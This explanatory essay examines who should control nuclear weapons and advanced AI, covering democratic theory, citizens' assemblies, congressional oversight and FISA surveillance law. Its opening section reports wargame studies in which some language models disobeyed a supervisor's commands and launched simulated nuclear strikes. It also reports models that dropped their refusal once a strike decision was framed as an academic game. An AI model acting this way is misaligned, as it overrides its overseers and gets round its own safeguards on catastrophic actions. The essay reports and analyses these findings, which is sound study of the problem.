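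Other experiments show how much design can affect results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins outright by launching them. Some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but played once the researcher presented the decision as an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion. That study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so it is weaker evidence about war.

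We can't infer from these studies how often a model would start a nuclear war, and no government is known to have asked one to decide. The studies are better evidence about models as advisers. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Three of the models made nuclear choices more often when the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. A leader who dislikes the first advice could therefore ask again, or describe the crisis in more alarming terms, and then present the new answer to the cabinet as support for their decision.

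A model might also ignore its orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. It argues that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model would not escalate catastrophically, which would make an arms control agreement on such systems very hard to enforce.

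### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. China and the United States made the commitment jointly in November 2024. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. It reports that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations a low priority for now, apart from uses such as cybersecurity. The department is more interested in AI for intelligence analysis and planning, and has used it for both in Iran.

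These are political statements that no inspector can check, and they cover only the final decision. A president could keep full control of the launch order while AI systems determined which radar signals counted as an attack and which options the president saw.

Attempts to go further have stalled. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, even though each of the first four has made its own pledge. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source, attributes the lack of support from nuclear-armed states to vague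 wording that might restrict military development.

The same outlet, citing the *South China Morning Post*, said that Washington, Moscow and Beijing were discussing a joint pledge on the sidelines of a summit in Shenzhen. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued there on 19 November 2026 repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported no arms control commitments and mentioned no clause on AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* noted that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

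India told the United Nations in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, ETV Bharat reported.

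### When secrecy and speed prevent disasters

Defenders of swift command argue that it keeps the peace, because an enemy might be tempted to strike first if it thought America needed a vote in Congress before retaliating. The command system therefore has to work during and after an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it consists of about 250 separate systems. The president's sole authority also began partly as a restraint. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, which took the decision away from the generals.

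This is a good argument for being able to retaliate, but a weaker one for letting one person start a nuclear war. A president who is considering a first strike in a slow-moving crisis usually has time to consult others. Even after a surprise attack, the missile submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president would not have to respond within minutes. Waiting for the first explosion is risky because an attack might destroy land-based missiles or kill the people with authority to respond, but it prevents a president from starting a war over a false alarm caused by a training tape.

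Secrecy has also prevented disasters. American analysts identified Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, and President Kennedy kept the discovery from the public for six days. Most of his advisers favoured an air strike at first. With time to argue in private, many changed their minds, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He later secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped Khrushchev back down. If the news had leaked on the first day, public pressure might have forced an attack.

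Kennedy hid the crisis from outsiders but let his advisers contradict one another. The recordings of their meetings run to 43 hours. Peng Dehuai also raised his objections in private, but Mao dismissed him for raising them.

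## The case for democratic control and the objections to it

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose who could argue with him. Democratic oversight takes that choice away from leaders, because voters, legislators and reporters can contradict them without being invited to. Supporters give three main reasons for extending it to AI: people who would suffer in a disaster deserve a say in whether to risk one, leaders who can lose office try harder to prevent disasters, and open criticism exposes mistakes.

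The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined much of this argument as it applies to nuclear weapons. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). He returned to the problem in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is rule by an expert and virtuous few, which Plato described in *The Republic*.

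### A say for the people at risk

1. People whose lives a decision puts at grave risk are entitled to a share in making it.
2. A government's decisions about advanced AI could put everyone in the country at grave risk.
3. Everyone in the country is therefore entitled to a share in those decisions.

Citizens can exercise democratic control without voting on each use of a technology. In aviation, for example, they help elect the legislators who write the rules. Dahl's concern was whether citizens had delegated a decision or "alienated" it, meaning that they had lost control of it even though elections continued. In passages quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he argues that people can delegate safely only if they know enough to set the terms. He thought Americans had alienated decisions about nuclear weapons, and he doubted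 that they could recover control they had never had. A classified AI programme would raise the same problem, because voters who didn't know it existed could not set its terms.

Foreign Policy In Focus calls Dahl's remedies too timid and favors abolishing nuclear weapons over adapting democracy to them. Some people similarly favor banning superintelligence. But someone would still have to adopt and enforce the ban, so the question of who decides would remain.

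### Should experts decide?

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he adapted from his book and gave in Chile under military rule, Dahl (1985) accepts that nuclear weapons are probably the best case for guardianship. He reasons that few subjects are as complicated and none has such serious consequences.

He replies that technical knowledge does not settle moral questions, such as whether a country that has lost its cities should destroy the enemy's in return, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. A physicist can estimate the deaths but has no special authority to say whether they are justified. Similarly, an engineer can measure how often a policing model accuses innocent people, but not how many false arrests are acceptable to prevent one bombing.

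Experts also get technical matters wrong. When the United States put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the headquarters responsible for warning of a missile attack had no reliable backup electricity supply. The official in charge of the "Football", the briefcase with the president's nuclear launch messages, later wrote that no president could open it, because only a few aides and officers knew the combination.

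Some choices would have no expert answer even with perfect information. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, and most people choose the certain option. When people hear the same programmes described by the number who will die, most choose the gamble, and experts switch as often as everyone else.

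Finally, guardians might be wise but selfish. Citizens can vote out a president who abuses delegated power, but they could remove a guardian only by revolution.

Dahl's examples of expert error come from a democracy, so they also show that elections can fail to prevent mistakes. He points out that the public seldom learns of such errors in time. His argument is much stronger against letting experts rule than against relying on them. Unelected central bankers set interest rates, but legislators wrote their mandate and can change it. An AI safety agency could work the same way.

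### Famine and the fear of losing office

1. Leaders want to stay in office.
2. In a democracy with a free press, voters can learn about a disaster and remove the leaders who allowed it.
3. Democratic leaders therefore have a stronger reason to prevent disasters than leaders whom nobody can remove.

The best-known evidence is about famine. Sen (1999) wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, and he says famines stopped abruptly once the country became a multiparty democracy. Most famine victims starve because they have lost their income and cannot buy food, so a government can save them fairly cheaply by offering paid work. India avoided famine during the drought of 1973, as did Botswana and Zimbabwe during droughts in the early 1980s.

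Votes alone cannot explain this. Sen points out on Oxford University Press's blog that a famine usually threatens less than 10% of the population. The victims are too few to swing most elections. Other voters have to hear about them and care, so much of the protection comes from reporting and public argument.

Critics dispute several cases in which democracies are said to have avoided famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argues that the Indian state of Bihar had a famine in 1966–67, and the authorities declared one in April 1967. One survey found that average food intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. The death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, against a normal rate of about 10. In a state of roughly 50 million people, this would mean about 200,000 extra deaths, although Bihar's death records were unreliable. Even the lowest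 estimate of the death rate in China's famine of 1959–61 is around 25 per thousand, so Bihar is stronger evidence against the claim that democracies have no famines than against the claim that their famines are milder.

Sudan is a harder case for Sen because it had competitive elections and a free press when a severe famine struck the south in 1986–89. Southerners were underrepresented in the National Assembly, and the press largely ignored them. Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan was not a functioning democracy in the south, where civil war had prevented voting in many places. But if a country stops counting as a functioning democracy whenever it has a famine, Sen's claim is true by definition.

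Sen says that democracies avoid famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Kenya was the only African country to avoid famine entirely after independence, although it had not been a democracy. This is consistent with Sen's claim, since he does not say that only democracies avoid famine, but it suggests that something besides elections can prevent one.

Sen himself calls famine the easiest case to analyse. Hunger builds up over months, reporters can photograph it, and governments know the remedy. An AI system that wrongly stops people's benefits would be fairly similar. A sudden attack by automated weapons would be different because voters could punish the leader only afterwards, if at all. A leader who is planning a coup has the least fear of being voted out, because they do not expect to face another election.

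### Open criticism and Condorcet's jury theorem

1. Every government makes mistakes, and the officials who made them are often slow to notice or admit them.
2. If anyone may criticise the government, more people look for its mistakes and officials find them harder to ignore.
3. Open criticism therefore helps a country correct more of its mistakes, and sooner.

This argument depends less on elections. Nigeria's military government allowed a relatively free press in 1973, and newspaper reports helped bring aid to the drought-stricken north. China had neither a free press nor opposition parties, and Sen blames this for its famine policies going uncorrected for three years. Mao later acknowledged part of the problem in a speech that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, saying that without democracy leaders don't understand what is happening below them. He used "democracy" to mean more honest discussion within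 the party's system, not elections.

Secrecy weakens this protection. According to van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, American nuclear documents stay classified for an average of 57 years. By then most of the officials responsible have retired or died, and critics can correct only the historical record.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than its members. His jury theorem assumes that there are two options, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time.

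The theorem can also count against democracy. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Critics of democracy say this describes voters on technical subjects, since hardly anyone has time to study AI safety.

Shared mistakes are much more dangerous than ignorance, because the errors of ignorant voters can cancel out. Suppose 900 of 1,000 voters guess at random and the other 100 know the answer. The guesses split almost evenly, so the informed voters decide the result and the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if propaganda makes each of the 900 right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less than 1% of the time.

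Correlated error weakens the result even when voters are slightly better than chance. If 10 of the 101 voters copy a broadcaster that is also right 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to about 75%. If 30 copy it, the accuracy falls to 55%, no better than one person's. The same could happen, without anyone intending it, if many citizens ask the same AI model for political advice.

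The theorem does not prove that voters beat experts. The majority view of five independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would also be right 84% of the time. But a president's advisers often read the same intelligence report, so their errors are correlated too. The theorem does not apply to Dahl's moral questions unless they have correct answers that voters tend to recognise. The best case for involving many people is that outsiders bring different information, and for that they need a free press and schools as well as a vote.

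### Is democracy too slow, and would it lose to China?

A legislature has no time to debate once a missile is in the air, but there is more time to decide whether to strike first. According to van Buuren, the United States estimated in 1985 that it would have two or three days to make that decision if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Legislators can also approve rules in advance. For instance, they could let an AI system block a cyberattack immediately but require a separate decision before it attacks anyone's computers in return.

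Some object that a democracy that stops to consult its citizens will lose the race for advanced AI to a dictatorship like China that doesn't. The democracy might then have little say in what followed. But it is far from clear that dictatorships are faster. Sen examined a similar claim by Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former leader, that authoritarian government is better for economic growth. Singapore and China grew quickly, but so did democratic Botswana, and broader studies found no clear relationship between authoritarian government and growth.

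Many democratic checks would not slow AI research at all. Requiring police to get a warrant before they use AI to search people's messages would not set a country back in a technological race. A pause in training frontier models could set it back a good deal if China did not join. The objection is therefore a strong reason for a country not to limit its AI development alone, but it gives little reason to oppose limits on what officials do to citizens.

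Even joint restraint would require rivals to inspect each other. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such measures for AI today but might if they came to fear a catastrophe.

### Oppressed minorities and foreigners without a vote

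A majority can use AI against a minority as thoroughly as a dictator can. In 1942 the United States began to imprison about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. The policy was popular, and the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding them from the West Coast. Sen answers that democracy is more than majority rule and also requires legal rights and free discussion. That is right as a definition, but those rights did not protect the people who were imprisoned. A democracy may correct its injustices more reliably than a dictatorship, but still do so decades too late. Congress apologised and promised each survivor $20,000 in 1988, and the first payments came in 1990.

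Foreigners have even less protection, because they cannot vote against a government whose weapons might kill them. Van Buuren considers two principles, one giving a say to everyone a decision affects and the other to everyone the state coerces, including by threats. Nuclear weapons threaten people everywhere, so under both principles even a perfectly democratic nuclear state would exclude most of the people entitled to take part. The same problem would arise if one country gained an overwhelming lead in military AI.

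Foreigners cannot vote in a national democracy, which is a reason to supplement it with treaties and international inspection. This is not a reason to prefer a dictatorship, where foreigners have no vote either. Treaties and inspection give foreigners a voice only through their governments, many of which are not democratic.

### The worry that government is too weak

Court-imposed limits on a government do not restrain terrorists or reckless companies. Nick Bostrom makes the broadest version of this argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

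Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a very wide range of motives. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade.

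One of his examples is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be about 8,000 people today. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Punishing offenders afterwards would be useless, so the state would have to prevent nearly every attempt.

Bostrom considers restricting dangerous research and changing people's motives, but doubts these would be enough. He thinks more reliable protection would require extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of danger. He does not propose introducing it now, and recognises it could make tyranny worse.

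If a black ball exists, an elected government has as much reason as a dictator to stop people from using it. However, nobody has shown that AI will let one ordinary person destroy a civilisation. The freedom tag is also the tool that a would-be autocrat needs, so a country that adopted it would accept a greater risk of permanent tyranny in return for a smaller risk of devastation. This would be reasonable only if the reduction in the risk of devastation outweighed the increase in the risk of tyranny, and there are no good estimates of either.

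Barnett starts from a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He says governments may one day decide that frontier AI is too dangerous to continue, and asks whether they will still be able to stop it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worried that AI could cause human extinction.

His plan relies on the number of chips needed for training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors could watch a small number of large data centres. This would work only if nobody had yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once somebody had, its weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and other countries could never be sure that every copy had been deleted.

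Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 after five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest. Smuggled chips, training spread over many small sites, and public dependence on AI could also make a halt harder. Barnett rates all three as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress as almost impossible.

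He wants governments to track chips now, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries and require companies to report what their models can do. This is much less intrusive than the freedom tag, because it monitors data centres instead of people. A full halt might also require governments to restrict some AI research and interview researchers about their work, which could give officials a pretext to silence critics. The plan also assumes that governments would use the tracking system only for restraint, but a government that knew where every chip was could also confiscate its opponents' chips.

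Veitch (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither democracies nor dictatorships can hold autonomous AI to account. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't punish it or ask what it intended. Some AI agents can already operate and move money on decentralised networks that governments find hard to supervise. States are also coming to depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate.

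Veitch identifies a gap, but he underestimates what states can do to the people and companies behind the software. Courts already hold owners liable for harm caused by their dogs, which, like software, aren't legal persons. In June 2026 a single letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Veitch's argument is more convincing for software that has no identifiable owner and runs in many countries.

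A government can be weak against companies and still be dangerous to citizens, because regulating companies and spying on citizens require different powers. Inspecting a large data centre requires engineers and legal access, while reading citizens' messages requires permission for surveillance. A legislature can authorise the inspections without authorising the surveillance. Concern about weak government is a reason to give the state more expertise and authority over AI developers, but it doesn't justify letting officials use these powers without supervision.

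### Collingridge's dilemma

Legislators also have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought their worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

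Barnett advises acting early but also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which makes his advice hard to apply. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but one that acts now may restrict the wrong thing.

Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they prove mistaken. For example, a benefits ministry can abandon a bad AI system only if it has kept enough trained staff to work without it. His advice also applies to controls. A reporting requirement is easy to repeal, but a surveillance agency is harder to close because it acquires staff, contractors and political allies who will defend it.

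### Citizens' assemblies and public input

In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) proposed a way for ordinary people to become informed enough to judge difficult policies. A "minipopulus" of about 1,000 randomly chosen citizens would spend a year on one issue with help from scholars, then rank the options. Officials could disagree with the ranking but would have to explain why. Carson and Martin (2002), in *Random selection of citizens for technological decision making*, argue that random selection produces a representative group that vested interests find harder to influence. The method works only if the members are interested and willing to deliberate.

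Governments and companies have since tried smaller or shorter versions:

| Trial | Participants | Result | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system, 2004 | 160 | Members voted 146 to 7 for a new system; 57.7% of voters agreed in 2005, short of the 60% required | No |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | 99 | 64% of members backed abortion without restriction as to reasons; 66.4% of voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018 | No, but the referendum did |
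| France, climate, 2019–20 | 150 | 149 proposals, of which President Macron accepted 146 | No |
| Anthropic, rules for a chatbot, 2023 | About 1,000 | A set of rules for an experimental model | No |
| Belgium, AI policy, 2024 | 60 | Nine messages to European leaders | No |
| Taiwan, fraudulent online advertisements, 2024 | About 450 | Strong support for making platforms verify advertisers | No, but parliament passed a law that July |

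These trials show that randomly chosen people can handle complicated subjects and agree on detailed recommendations. They provide less evidence about whether governments will follow those recommendations. Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", but his government weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

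Anthropic's experiment came closest to letting the public write rules for an AI model. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. But Anthropic still decided what to use. It did not release that model, though it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

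Some reformers want citizens' assemblies to have real power. Since 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had to respond to its assemblies and explain why it rejects a recommendation, much as Dahl suggested. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, go further, proposing that citizens and other affected groups share authority over high-risk AI and have the right to veto it. They concede that their proposal includes few ways to make powerful companies or governments comply, and no clear method for deciding who legitimately represents a community. Their timetable allows four years to make the rules for high-risk systems fully compulsory. An assembly with a veto would also need some check on its members, because voters could not remove them. Dahl avoided this problem by leaving the final decision with elected officials, but they could then ignore the assembly's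 advice as long as they gave their reasons.

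## How courts, legislatures and watchdogs check the state, and where they fail

A citizens' assembly can usually only advise. Congress, the courts and voters have legal power over the executive, and inspectors, whistleblowers and reporters supply many of the facts those three act on. All of them need information that the executive largely controls.

| Check | Information it needs | What it can compel | Time it takes | How an executive can escape it |
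|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Budgets, testimony and secret documents | Testimony, spending cuts, new laws | Months or years | Withholding documents, vetoing bills, acting before members find out |
| Courts | A plaintiff who can prove harm | An end to a policy, or a prisoner's release | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Secrecy that keeps victims from knowing, or a new legal basis for the same policy |
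| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Documents, but no change of policy | Months or years | Dismissing them, or blocking an inquiry on security grounds |
| Independent agencies | Reports from those they supervise | Rules and fines, where a statute allows | Months or years | Replacing the members or leaving seats empty |
| Whistleblowers and the press | An insider willing to talk | Nothing directly | Days after a leak, which may take decades to come | Classification and prosecution |
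| Elections | Public knowledge of what officials did | The leaders' removal | Two to six years in the US | Hiding the facts until after the vote |

On paper Congress is the strongest of these checks, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A president with 34 loyal senators can keep a policy that the other 66 and the whole House want to end. Committees can demand testimony, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute officials who refuse. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the president he served had left office. Even Congress's control of spending has limits. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, while a lawsuit over the money continued.

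### Congress and the atomic bomb

Congress paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, though only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. After the war, it had to legislate for a technology whose history it did not know. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the nuclear programme away from the army and gave it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act also barred officials from sharing most nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored it, later told Winston Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had seen the secret wartime agreement that promised Britain full cooperation.

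To prevent such ignorance in future, the act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own expert staff and, unlike most joint committees, could send bills to both chambers.

This access led to better safeguards on nuclear weapons. In late 1960 members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places with one young American sentry as the only safeguard. The generals had known about the sentries for years and had not treated them as a problem. The committee members pressed for electronic locks, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

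The committee was much worse at questioning whether the programme should grow. McMahon and his staff lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. The committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957, six years after the government began open-air bomb tests in Nevada, and those tests did not stop for good until 1962. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

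Part of the trouble was that the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear energy as well as regulate it, and members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gained influence as the industry grew. Congress split the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. A committee with the same access to classified AI programmes would probably catch some dangerous practices, but its members could also become the programmes' strongest supporters in Congress.

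### The Church Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress learned about abuses by the intelligence agencies largely from a newspaper. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, and a month later the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. Its staff interviewed about 800 witnesses and found that three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of most international telegrams since 1945, without a warrant. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Church warned that there would be "no place to hide" if a dictator turned the NSA's technology on Americans.

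The Church Committee led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. But the telegram programme had run for 30 years under presidents of both parties, and it ended only as the committee began asking about it.

Legislators also need help understanding technology. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office produced about 750 studies. One, in 1984, concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote to guide public policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. Another report, in 1988, warned that the software for such a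 defence could fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it against a real attack.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment often took one or two years to finish its larger studies, which was too slow to inform many votes, and it could not make Congress follow its advice. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the office to save about $22 million a year. Supporters of the closure said universities and other congressional agencies could do the work. But few people at those institutions could read classified files, so Congress lost much of its ability to question the Pentagon's technical claims.

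### What the intelligence court's approval rate shows

The FISA court meets in secret and normally hears only the government. From 1979 to 2012, agencies made 33,900 requests and judges denied 11, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* Critics often cite this 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court approves anything.

A court's high approval rate for wiretap applications cannot show whether the court is strict or lax, because government lawyers choose what to file. Suppose the FBI wants 100 wiretaps and only 80 meet the legal standard. If the lawyers know the court is strict, they file only those 80, and if the court is lax, they file all 100. The court approves every application in both cases.

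Judges also ask for changes before the government files a final version. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court substantially modified nearly a quarter of requests, according to Reason's *FISA Court Changes Many Surveillance Requests Before Approval*. The court can look tough or passive in the same year, depending on whether the count includes drafts. For 2025 the courts' administrative office counted 257 proposed applications. Judges granted 157 as written, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so they changed or refused 39%. The Justice Department counted only final applications for electronic surveillance and reported changes to eight of about 250, or 3%.

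Lawfare, a website on national security law, found that ordinary judges approved an even higher share of criminal wiretap requests from 2008 to 2012 than the FISA court did of the requests it received. But a criminal defendant can usually challenge the wiretap at trial, while most people the FISA court lets agencies watch never learn that they were watched.

Frequently modifying surveillance applications doesn't prove that a court is an effective check. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, but in the same period it kept renewing the domestic phone-records programme. After Edward Snowden exposed that programme, an ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it.

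Later checks of approved applications are better evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, though the department later said that few of the errors were serious. Judges who hear only the government's side can decide whether an application would meet the law if its facts were true, but they have little way to check those facts. Since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, mainly in cases that raise new legal questions.

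An executive can also bypass the court. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without seeking the court's approval. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the government's request. Congress then legalised much of the practice.

### Surveillance law after its expiry date

Section 702 of FISA came out of that compromise in 2008. It lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court approves the general procedures once a year instead of approving each target. When a target and an American exchange messages, the American's messages go into the database too, and the FBI may search for them by the American's name without a warrant.

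Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702 and into every renewal. This is useful because the executive has to ask Congress to extend the law, and Congress has made most of its changes to the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In 2026 Congress let the date pass. Democrats refused to support an extension while Trump wanted Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. A temporary extension failed in the House 198 to 218, as Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports.

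The law lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance went on. An order that the court issued in March remains valid for a year, and companies must keep obeying it. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) puts the penalty for refusing at $250,000 a day and gives the court 30 days to settle a company's challenge. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

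The lapse will matter more when the order runs out in March 2027. The government would then generally need a separate order for each target it watches through American companies. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), it had 349,823 targets in 2025, about 1,360 times the number of applications the court received that year. The executive might look for another legal basis. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

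Officials have a serious case for renewing the programme. They say it has helped disrupt terrorist plots, investigate ransomware and find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri, and that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on it. They also say the FBI has reformed. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

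That fall may partly reflect what agencies counted. An unpublished court ruling reportedly criticised the FBI, the CIA and the NSA for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Auditors cannot review searches that were not logged. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the government was supposed to declassify the ruling by 13 September but had not done so by mid-November. Legislators are therefore debating the law without a public account of the most relevant judgment. In 2025, the FBI also closed an office that monitored Section 702 abuses, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

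A warrant would at least create a document for someone to check. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, points out that investigators could count the errors in the Page applications because agents had sworn to the applications' contents, whereas a search of the database leaves only a log entry. Officials reply that a second approval is legally unnecessary because agencies obtained the messages lawfully, and that it would slow urgent work.

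Ordinary courts have taken up the question very slowly, while the government can force a company to comply within weeks. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, in 2011 for trying to support terrorism. He had already pleaded guilty when the government told him, in 2014, that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In early 2025, more than 13 years after his arrest, a federal judge published a ruling that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for his messages, but she let the evidence stand and the ruling did not free him. She was the first judge to require such a warrant, and the case then went to the appeals court for a second time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

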